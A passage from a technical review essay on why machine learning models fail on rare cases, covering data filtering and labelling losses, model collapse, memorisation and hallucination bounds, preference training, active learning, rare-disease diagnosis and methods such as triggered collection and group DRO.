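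In their experiments, Mohri and colleagues found that sufficiently large models did better when trained for long enough on unfiltered web text than on any filtered version. But they measured average prediction error, which could improve without any gain on rare cases. They also estimate that training on the whole web crawl unfiltered would take about 10³⁰ operations to beat a common filter, some 2,000 times as many as the largest training run they cite. For smaller collections, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that repeated training on a small amount of strictly filtered German text beat a single pass over more, less filtered text. Developers still have good reasons to filter, even if they lose some rare cases by doing so.

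The losses from recording, labelling and cleaning add up. Suppose the benefits office samples a million files, including 100 living claimants whom the register lists as dead. Only 40 of them complain, so the other 60 are recorded as ordinary deaths. Annotators, following guidelines to trust the register, label 20 of the 40 as deaths too. A cleaning rule then deletes 12 of the remaining 20, because a dead person who receives payments looks like a data-entry error, and only 8 of the original 100 stay in the data with the correct label.

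| After | Labelled as living | Labelled as dead |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 40 | 60 |
| Labelling | 20 | 80 |
| Cleaning | 8 | 80 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why counting the missing examples understates the problem. The model learns the right response from eight files and the wrong one from 80. Collecting more files in the same way would leave the ratio at ten to one.

### Training on model output

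Developers increasingly train models on text or images that other models produced. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that repeating this process can cause what they call model collapse, in which rare cases disappear first and the model's output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data.

Rare cases disappear first in a simplified setup where each model only reproduces the frequencies in its training data and its output becomes the next model's training set. If a case type appears five times in an average training set, the chance that the first set lacks it is under 1%. But if that set contains only three examples, the model's output will contain about three on average, and the next set may contain one. Once the count reaches zero, the type cannot return. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared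 is about 42%. For a type with 100 expected examples, the chance is less than one in ten million.

Real models do more than copy frequencies, but experiments have found the same pattern. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes earlier work on image generators in which the tails of the distribution collapsed after five to ten rounds of training only on model output. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), theoretical work has found that collapse cuts off the tail of a power law rather than shrinking all frequencies evenly. A test of average quality could therefore miss the early stages of collapse.

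Real data can bring lost types back. In the example above, if a tenth of each new training set is fresh real cases, a lost type has about a 39% chance of returning in each round. Shumailov and colleagues found that a language model deteriorated only slightly when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on model output, but developers can reduce it by adding that output to their real data instead of replacing the real data with it.

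Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training can stay stable if the first model is good and the share of real data stays high, but also a theoretical result that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Both could be true, since a model may stop getting worse and still be worse than one trained only on real data. For rare cases, the source of the real data matters as well as the amount, because new data that have passed through the same filters will not restore what the filters removed.

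Model collapse is a danger for developers who train repeatedly on unselected model output, but the experiments on it are weak evidence that current models have lost rare cases. Most of those experiments use far less real data than a careful developer would. Developers can also generate rare cases on purpose, which would counteract the loss.

### Rare events that people write about

Text over-represents some rare events because people write about what is remarkable and leave out what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, found that web text mentions murdering far more often than blinking or exhaling. Using word counts to estimate how often these events happen would therefore make murder seem more common than exhaling.

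Medical journals have a similar bias. Doctors publish case reports because the patient was unusual, and they rarely write up ordinary colds. Newspapers report many of the lottery jackpots that would be missing from Koopman's ticket records, because reporters seek out the winners.

This is strong evidence that rare cases are not always scarce in training data. In the text used to train language models, disasters, crimes, strange illnesses and other events that make good stories are not scarce. Rare cases are more likely to be scarce in data that a system records as it works, such as sensor logs and claim files, because nobody adds extra copies of the interesting ones. Text can also cover an event heavily but leave out what a system would need to handle it. A thousand articles about a plane crash may contain very little about what the instruments showed a minute earlier.

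The rare cases most likely to be under-represented are those that nobody had a reason or an opportunity to write down. They include people who were wrongly refused, when the refusal itself kept anyone from learning it was a mistake, and errors that look like routine successes in the file. The argument for both is based mainly on how organisations collect data, because counting these cases directly would require the missing records. Badhe and colleagues add practical knowledge that experts seldom put in writing, the procedural rules of lower courts, and the history of communities whose records were digitised late. New combinations of familiar things are also scarce in the data because so many are possible.

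A situation can be common in one dataset and absent from another. Newspapers often report on living people whom a government has declared dead, so a language model's training data probably includes several such stories. A model trained only on a benefits office's files would mostly learn that the official record of deaths is correct.

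## What a model learns from cases it has seen once or never

Some rare cases do reach the training data with the right label, though often only once or a few times. What a model learns from them depends on how much weight they carry in training and whether they share a pattern with other cases.

### How training weighs rare cases

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step aims to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. Developers usually average the loss over all the training examples. If case type k makes up a share pₖ of the data and the model's average loss on it is Lₖ, then

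average loss = Σₖ pₖ × Lₖ

Type k's expected contribution to each step is therefore proportional to pₖ. By default, a type that makes up one example in a million gets a millionth of the weight, even if an error on it does fifty times the usual harm, because the formula has no term for harm. Developers can change this by reweighting the examples.

As a model learns common types of example, their loss falls and they lose some of their influence on training. But if each step uses 1,000 examples, a one-in-a-million type still appears only about once in 1,000 steps. Badhe and colleagues note that updates from common data can overwrite what the model learned from a rare example before it sees another. Frequency does not fully determine what a model learns or forgets, however. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked models' knowledge over stretches of 20,000 steps and found that the models learned about 8% of facts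 that appeared one to ten times in a stretch and forgot about 5% of those that appeared over 1,000 times.

In small models, the effect of frequency can be abrupt. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost nothing when the biographies made up 30% of the text, but recalled about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. A smaller model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

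Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Average loss falls most when the model uses each unit of capacity where it reduces the loss most, so the model doesn't learn facts that appear too rarely. In one experiment, deleting half the biographies raised a model's accuracy from near zero to 37%, because each remaining biography then appeared twice as often. Adding many kinds of rare case to the data, with one example of each, could therefore teach a small model very little.

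The threshold falls as models grow. In the biography tests, it was roughly inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern for Wikipedia facts in three families of existing models, though the slope varied. The largest model in their own experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. Today's largest models have hundreds of times as many, so their thresholds are probably far lower.

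### Estimating what the data lack

A model cannot memorise a case type that never appeared in its data. The chance that the next case is of such a type is called the missing mass. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the data alone. The estimate is the singleton rate, the share of examples whose type appears exactly once.

Suppose a benefits office has 20 files of seven types. Three types appear eight, five and three times, and the other four appear once each. The singleton rate, which is the share of files whose type appears only once, is 4/20, so the next file has roughly a 20% chance of being of a new type. Dividing by the number of types instead of the number of files would wrongly give 4/7, or 57%.

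If someone removes one file at random, there is a 4 in 20 chance that the other 19 contain nothing of its type. In that case, anyone who had seen only those 19 would find a new type in the 20th. The estimate is rough with so few files, but its error shrinks approximately in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to predict how often language models state falsehoods. Their result concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions well. It covers only facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't infer a person's birthday if its training text omits it. But text about birthdays usually gives a date, so a model that imitates that text will also give one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

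Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They proved that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. The proof requires only a weak form of calibration, and ordinary pretraining pushes models towards it.

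With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate for birthdays is about 19%. With a million examples, it falls to just under 8%, because the third term is much larger. The rule that 20% singletons imply about 20% errors therefore holds only for large datasets.

Kalai and colleagues show that a model can come close to the minimum error rate by memorising every answer in its data and guessing the rest, so the errors need not fall on the singletons. The number of singletons helps estimate how many questions are about people who never appeared in the data. A model that also forgets the people it saw once will do worse than the minimum.

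The bound assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text, so if they ask about obscure people more often than that, they will see more errors. The bound also stops applying if later training makes the model less calibrated, as happened with GPT-4. A program that looked up birthdays in a database and otherwise declined to answer would make no such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing nevertheless persists after later training, partly because most tests reward it.

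Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. Under assumptions similar to Kalai and Vempala's, they proved that any model that makes statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, make some false ones, and that more data alone does not prevent this. But the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn to judge whether statements it has never seen are true.

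Exceptional situations often involve both kinds of knowledge. No pattern in the training data reveals whether a particular claimant is alive, so a model cannot know without checking. It can, however, learn the rule for handling her case, which is to look for evidence that she is alive before stopping her payments. The singleton bound applies only to the model's knowledge of the claimant, not to how reliably it follows that rule.

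### Why accurate models memorise single examples

When a type of case appears only once in the training data, training can fit that example or treat it as noise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate model usually has to fit it. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, one example isn't enough to tell whether its type occurs about once in 50,000 cases and will come up again, or once in 50 million and will hardly ever matter.

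Memorising the extremely rare types costs little, while ignoring the others costs a lot, because together they make up a sizeable share of future cases. Feldman defines memorisation as the difference between two probabilities:

memorisation = P(right on the example, if trained with it) − P(right on it, if trained without it)

A model that gets an example right 95% of the time after training on it, and 10% of the time otherwise, has a memorisation score of 0.85. Feldman's main result then gives a minimum cost for failing to fit singletons:

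expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a type that appeared once in the data. In Feldman's example, the dataset has 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types whose frequencies follow the simplest power law. About 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common answers to choose from, even the best possible model would be wrong about 15% of the time. A model that learned nothing from the singletons would be wrong about 7 percentage points more often.

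The argument assumes that nothing else in the data reveals the right answer for a rare type, which is often false. Experiments still support its main prediction. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from standard image collections made models trained on the remaining images significantly less accurate. They also found many cases where a model needed one particular training image to recognise a similar, unusual test image.

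If accurate models have to memorise single examples, then techniques that prevent memorisation should reduce accuracy most on rare cases. Differential privacy, one such technique, limits how much any one person's record can change the trained model. Feldman cites an experiment in which it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Other work he cites found that accuracy fell more for groups with fewer examples. Compressing a model so that it takes less computation to run also limits what it can memorise, and Feldman's theory predicts a similar loss of accuracy.

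The records that a model needs most can also be the most sensitive. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes simple tasks in which any nearly optimal model must store almost everything about many of the examples that are the only ones of their kind in its training data. This includes irrelevant details, because a single example does not show which of its details matter. In the benefits office, if a model has seen only one file of a living claimant whom the register lists as dead, it might have to store her age and address along with the mistaken entry.

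Brown and colleagues also recovered singletons from simple classifiers they trained on artificial data, so the privacy risk is real, at least for such models. More examples reduce the conflict because they show which details recur. For some of the tasks, a much smaller model is enough once there is plenty of data.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that privacy methods should suppress noise but keep valid, unusual examples. Current methods tend to lose both, and the two are as hard to tell apart in privacy work as in data cleaning.

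### Accuracy and the number of documents

These theories suggest that models recall a fact more reliably when more documents mention it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this on models with public training data. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

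The document counts were rough, since only 33% of a sample of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The questions about rare facts do not seem to have been harder in themselves, because people who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong the first time. The second run had about 30% less training text, which made the model slightly worse overall, but the experiment is still good evidence that the documents helped cause the right answers.

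"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" concludes that models would have to become enormous to answer questions about rare facts well. The paper gives one quadrillion parameters in one place and more than a quintillion in another, thousands and millions of times the size of the largest model tested. Extrapolating that far provides only weak evidence, and both figures assume the model has no search tool.

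Later work has found the same relationship in newer models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, an open model, at six points in its training. Across languages, the chance that it recalled a fact rose roughly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, and this pattern appeared early in training.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and used software to check whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

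quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. According to this formula, ten times as many publications on a topic improve the references about as much as doubling the size of the model. Model size and number of publications together explain 60% of the variation in scores.

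DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of rarity, since it is hard to list ten correct references when only 32 publications exist. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between the model's score and the number of publications was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the model getting nearly all of its references right, which leaves little room for scores to differ between common and rare topics.

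Kalai and Vempala point out that the singleton theory does not explain why models invent references, because most publications appear several times in web text. They suggest limited capacity as another cause, and Smith and colleagues' results fit that explanation. The references that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less-cited papers.

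Studies like this one also depend on how researchers measure rarity. Smith and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data, so they used publication counts instead. Such substitutes can reflect the training data poorly. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often people, places and other entities appear in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and how often they appear in an actual training set.

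### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model may have learned a fact even if it answers a question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without that passage.

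By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored slightly less of the material from the least visited pages (94.5% of facts) than from the most visited (99.5%). But it could directly recall 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. When the model reasoned before answering, its recall improved by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 12.5.

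The method makes recall look worse than storage, because a model must pass all four tests to be counted as knowing a fact but only one of two to be counted as having stored it. Calderon and colleagues applied the same standard to rare and popular facts, so this does not explain the difference between them. A more serious limitation is that even the subject of a seldom-visited Wikipedia page is better documented than most exceptional situations. The results show that scarce data no longer prevents the strongest models from learning many obscure facts, but these results cannot be extended to cases that nobody published.

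If a model never stored a fact, looking it up can help more than reasoning. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models three passages from a Wikipedia search, the models no longer did badly on rare questions. The search worked slightly less well for rare facts, though, and it works only if someone has written the answer down where the system can find it.

### Preference training and sampling

After pretraining, developers often train a model on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

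This procedure can turn a majority view into nearly the only view. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, and the model initially gives each answer half the time. In the standard mathematical form of the method, training changes the odds of A over B to

(70/30)^(1/b)

where b is the strength of the penalty. If b is 1, the model ends up giving A 70% of the time, which matches the raters. If b is 0.25, it gives A 97% of the time, and if b is 0.1, more than 99.9%. Researchers call this preference collapse. It matters for exceptional situations because most raters may never have met one, and may prefer the answer that is right in ordinary cases.

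Badhe and colleagues add that the comparisons come mostly from common requests, and that models trained on them tend towards a generic style that omits specific but rare details. Such models also lean towards the opinions of wealthy, educated people in Western countries. This evidence is mainly about opinions and style, so it is less clear how much correct knowledge of rare cases preference training suppresses. The training can also help with rare cases by teaching a model to decline obscure questions instead of inventing answers, although the model may then decline some it could have answered correctly.

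The way a system selects its output can also exclude unlikely answers. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25%, 16%, 6% and 3% to five possible answers, and the one at 6% is right. A common method called nucleus sampling keeps the most likely answers until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 90%, and discards the rest. Here it keeps only the top three, so the right answer will never appear. Without the cut-off, it would appear at least once in ten attempts about 46% of the time. Real models choose text one fragment at a time, and the same rule applies to each fragment.

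The cut-off makes little difference to someone who asks only once, because without it the answer would still be wrong 94% of the time. The cut-off also removes many answers that are unlikely because they are nonsense. It does more harm when a user wants a range of possibilities, such as all the diseases that might explain a set of symptoms.

Other restrictions on output can have similar effects. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents a method that keeps a large model's output close to that of a much smaller one, to reduce the risk of copying protected text. In tests on biographies, loosening the restriction quickly restored accuracy for well-known people but helped less for obscure ones, partly because the large model was itself unreliable about them.

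### Rare cases that follow a rule

A model can often handle a case it has never seen if the right answer follows from a rule. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and no training set contains the sums of more than a small fraction of them. A model that has learned to add can still add the rest. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala exclude arithmetic from their bound.

Reasoning also helps with rare cases. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The word was equally rare for both models, so rarity alone cannot explain the errors.

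Models still need enough examples to learn the rule itself. Gu and colleagues replaced some of the mathematics in a training set with exercises on calculating the slope of a line between two points. Small models could not solve new exercises until slope exercises made up a large enough share of the data, and then they improved abruptly. Because the exercises used random numbers and seldom recurred, the models needed the method to be common in the data, rather than any particular exercise.

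Edge cases are especially hard to generalise to because the usual response is wrong for them. In Koopman's stop-sign example, what a car has learned about pedestrians may make it drive on when it should wait. Kalai and colleagues give the simpler example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model that relies on the usual association between lead and weight will wrongly answer lead.

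To generalise correctly, a model needs a broader principle that covers both the common case and the exception, for example, that official records can contain mistakes. If only one of two models has learned this principle from other text, they can respond very differently to their first living claimant who is listed as dead.

### Rare diseases

Diagnosis is a good test of these ideas because each rare disease affects few people, but together they affect about one in ten Americans. A language model's training data may include dozens of published case reports on a disease that most doctors never see, so a failure to diagnose it doesn't necessarily mean that the data lacked it.

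*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin and Wu, 2026) tested language models on the records of 145 hospital patients and found that even the leading models performed poorly. According to Badhe and colleagues, the open models in the study missed about 60% of the rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms and signs. The study used real clinical notes, so it is more realistic than tests based on tidy case descriptions. But the sample is small, and the 60% figure does not show how many of the same diseases doctors would have missed.

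Earlier results were mixed. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement to public tests that give models a structured list of symptoms instead of a full set of notes. This inflates the models' scores, because someone has already picked out the findings that matter. The same model could therefore score high on published cases and low on hospital notes.

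A model's first guess can also be wrong even when its reasoning is sound. Suppose a patient's symptoms are ten times as likely under a rare disease as under a common one, but the common disease is 1,000 times as frequent. The chance that the patient has the rare disease is about 1%, so a model that ranks diagnoses by probability should put the common disease first. But if the rare disease is dangerous and treatable, a doctor may still want to test for it, so the model should include it on the list.

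*Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes a system in which a small specialised model suggests rare diseases and a general language model considers them alongside common ones. The suggestions made the right disease more likely to appear among the general model's top five diagnoses, though it was seldom first. Suggestions from GPT-4o, a general model, helped less. Used alone, the specialised model would probably suggest rare diseases too often.

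This improvement fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models have often stored rare facts but fail to recall them without a cue. The suggestions may also have supplied knowledge that the general model lacked, so the improvement does not prove that the same thing happens in diagnosis. The test used GPT-4o and a version of Claude from 2025 or earlier, and *MIMIC-RD* dates from January 2026, so neither study covers the models released since. Newer models probably miss fewer than 60% of rare diseases, given how much reasoning and model size have improved the recall of rare facts. Measuring how much better they are would require testing them on the same hospital notes, along with doctors who see the same information.

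## Ways to collect or generate data on rare cases

Developers may know which cases their data lacks, such as driving on icy roads, or they may not. Getting more examples of a known type mostly takes money. Finding a type nobody has thought of is harder, and some of the standard methods can't do it at all.

### Triggered collection

A fleet of cars records far more than anyone can label, so engineers program the cars to save only certain moments. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers based on simple rules, such as hard braking, recognised content, such as an animal on the road, or errors, where events differ from the system's predictions. In shadow mode, a second program monitors the road without controlling the car, and the car saves the moments when the two programs' outputs differ. Annotators label the saved moments first.

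In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), the system keeps estimating how soon a simulated car would crash if it braked hard. If the estimate is under one second and a new plan can still avoid the crash, the system switches to that plan and saves the next two seconds of driving. In *CoReVLA* (2025), a safety driver wearing a virtual-reality headset takes over when the simulated car drives badly. The takeover prompts the system to store what the car had been doing and how the driver responded.

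Triggers take computing power as well as labelling time. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) notes that simple rules run efficiently on a car's own hardware, while triggers that require scene understanding need more computing power.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, instead searched logs it had already recorded. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, applied preset criteria, such as cyclists losing control or debris on the road, to 6,391,012 miles of driving. Software picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. Keeping the logs requires a lot of storage, but it lets Waymo search them again with new criteria, which it couldn't do if its cars had discarded the data.

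Fixed triggers also keep saving the same things. Reis and colleagues propose a closed loop, in which the value of a new case depends on what the dataset already contains:

value = V(current dataset, target dataset, new case)

The car estimates how far the collection is from its target, saves a new scene if it would narrow the gap, and then updates the estimate. If the target is 5,000 foggy scenes and the collection has 4,990, fog is no longer a reason to save a scene after ten more. The paper presents no experiments. Someone also has to set the target, though a target of diversity would at least favour unfamiliar scenes that nobody had named.

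In office software, staff can trigger data collection by flagging the system's failures. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 Airbnb support workers recorded which suggested answers they rejected and what knowledge the system lacked. After retraining on notes from more than 5,000 cases, the system found 70.8% of the relevant documents, up from 63.4%, and updates took weeks instead of three months. Reviewers agreed with the notes on missing knowledge 76.5% of the time when workers wrote them during the conversation and 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. These figures are averages over all requests, so performance on rare ones may not have improved.

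Many such systems change nothing until they find a pattern of errors. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that audits liability decisions at a logistics company. Human auditors check every case, and it takes at least five similar errors to start a revision of the rules. An error that occurs twice a year would take two and a half years to reach that number. The threshold is sensible, since otherwise one auditor's mistake could change the rules, and *Pioneer Agent* (2026) likewise checks that a weakness is systematic before retraining. But complaints don't always fall into clear groups. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) reports that, of 495 complaints about an NVIDIA chatbot, less than a tenth belonged to the two main error types identified.

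Triggers miss errors that look like successes. If the register wrongly lists a living claimant as dead, two models trained on the benefits office's past files would agree that the claimant is dead, and no clerk would overrule them, so nothing would flag the case.

A random sample can turn up case types missing from the data. If these types together make up 0.5% of cases, a sample of 1,000 will include about five such cases, even though the chance of finding any particular one-in-100,000 type is only 1%. Someone then has to look beyond the file, for instance by phoning the claimant.

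### Active learning

In active learning, developers train a model on a small labelled set, use it to choose which further examples people should label, and train it again. A common approach, uncertainty sampling, chooses the examples the model is least certain about.

When it works, choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In a simple example from MIT CSAIL's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, the error falls as 2⁻ⁿ with n chosen labels and as 1/n with n random ones. Reaching an error of 0.1% takes about 10 chosen labels or 1,000 random ones. But retraining a large model after every label takes a lot of compute, so developers usually label in batches.

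Suppose a model has to learn the income below which people qualify for a benefit. Each label near the middle of the uncertain range roughly halves that range. But if a few people with high incomes also qualify for some unusual reason, the model is confident that they don't, so it never selects their cases for labeling.

In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) studied this problem using hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of comments. They began with 50 comments attacking Muslims and 50 that were not religious hate speech, then used each method to select 1,000 more to label. They wanted to know whether the final classifier would also recognise attacks on other religious groups, even though the starting set contained no such attacks.

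| Method | Attacks on other groups recognised | Attacks on Muslims recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 49% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 2% | 10% |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% |

Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then chooses the unlabelled comments least like the labelled set. It did far better than the other two methods, but with every method, fewer than one in five of the flagged comments were flagged correctly. On news articles, almost every method recovered the missing topic, so a biased starting set does not always matter.

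Silcock and Löwe argue that uncertainty sampling failed because a classifier that has learned from attacks on Muslims is wrongly confident that other attacks are not hate speech, so it seldom selects them for labeling. That may be only part of the explanation. By their figures, uncertainty sampling found about 27 attacks on the missing groups, compared with about eight expected from random selection. Its classifier also missed most attacks on Muslims, so it seems to have become unlikely to label anything as hate speech.

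Active learning can also waste labels on examples that the model cannot learn from. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods on questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets, and found little or no improvement over choosing examples at random. The methods kept choosing questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading a sign. Removing these questions made active learning more efficient. Newer models can read signs, so they may benefit from questions that were wasted on the models tested.

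An example may also be uncertain because it is ambiguous, and *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) points out that people are more likely to label such examples wrongly. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared uncertainty sampling with random choice on three small datasets. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling did better by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points on average over the course of labelling. Wrong labels reduced this advantage more when they were concentrated on difficult examples than when they were spread evenly, but only on one dataset, and the average advantage never disappeared.

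Uy also found that the result can depend on the measure. On telescope data with correct labels, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. But at a false-alarm rate of 10%, its detection rate for real signals was about 9 percentage points lower. All these experiments used fairly small models. According to *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026), earlier work with large pretrained models had not systematically examined imbalanced data.

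### Near misses and incident reports

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings more widely.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA's analysts look for urgent hazards, remove identifying details, and put reports in a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that no one else noticed.

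Near misses are much more common than accidents. People report them in their own words, so a report can describe a problem that has no category. But the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary and people can't report what they don't notice. For example, a clerk can report almost stopping a living claimant's payments, but may never find out about the mistake if the payments do stop.

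A report must be linked to records from the time of the event it describes to be used as training data. An automated system can supply these records by saving its inputs whenever someone files a report.

### Communities and specialists

Developers can get some of the cases missing from their data from organisations that already know of them. Patient organisations keep registries of people with rare diseases, and a welfare charity may know dozens of living people whom official records list as dead, while each benefits office has seen only one such case. These collections leave out people who never asked for help. The developer also has to pay for the work and agree with the organisation on who controls the records.

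Specialists often know rules that nobody has written down. Zha and colleagues recorded the screens, clicks and typing of two expert auditors and had a language model turn the records into rules. Across five models, decisions were 69.2% accurate with the first set of rules, no better than the 70.3% without any. Studying the errors revealed conventions that the rules had missed. For example, a comment beginning with "C:" meant that the reviewer was reassigning liability, which amounted to an approval.

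Refining the rules took about 70 hours of expert time, while an automated version cost $5 to $10 per cycle. The automated version still needed cases that people had already decided correctly. It could learn what "C:" meant because reviewers used it repeatedly, but a convention that appeared only once in the records would be much harder to spot.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

Developers can also make better use of the rare cases they have. The simplest way is to give each one more weight in training. A more systematic method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, chooses the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on whichever group the model handles worst:

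minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss on group g. Suppose the common group makes up 95% of the data and developers are choosing between two models.

| | Loss on common group | Loss on rare group | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.145 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.205 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training favours model A, and group DRO favours model B. Counting every rare example three times would also favour B, but developers would have to choose that weight in advance, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights during training.

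A large model can make both objectives useless by memorising the whole training set. Its training loss is then close to zero for both groups, which leaves almost no error for either objective to correct, even if the model fails on new rare cases. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this in models trained to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. With either ordinary training or group DRO, the models classified only 41.1% of images correctly in the group where they did worst.

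Sagawa and colleagues fixed this with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. They penalised large parameter values a thousand times more heavily than usual. Group DRO then reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%. Its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.5% compared with 95.8%. On a language task, a stronger penalty did not help, but when training was stopped early, group DRO reached 77.7% on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training. On pictures of birds, group DRO helped somewhat even with standard settings.

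Strong regularisation limits memorisation, which may help a group of a thousand similar examples. But if Feldman is right that accurate models have to memorise singletons, it may also hurt types that appear only once. These tests would not detect that harm, because their smallest group had 56 examples.

This form of Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, so developers must already know which groups matter. Extra weight does not correct wrong labels, so it would not help the benefits office, where most files of living claimants were labelled as deaths.

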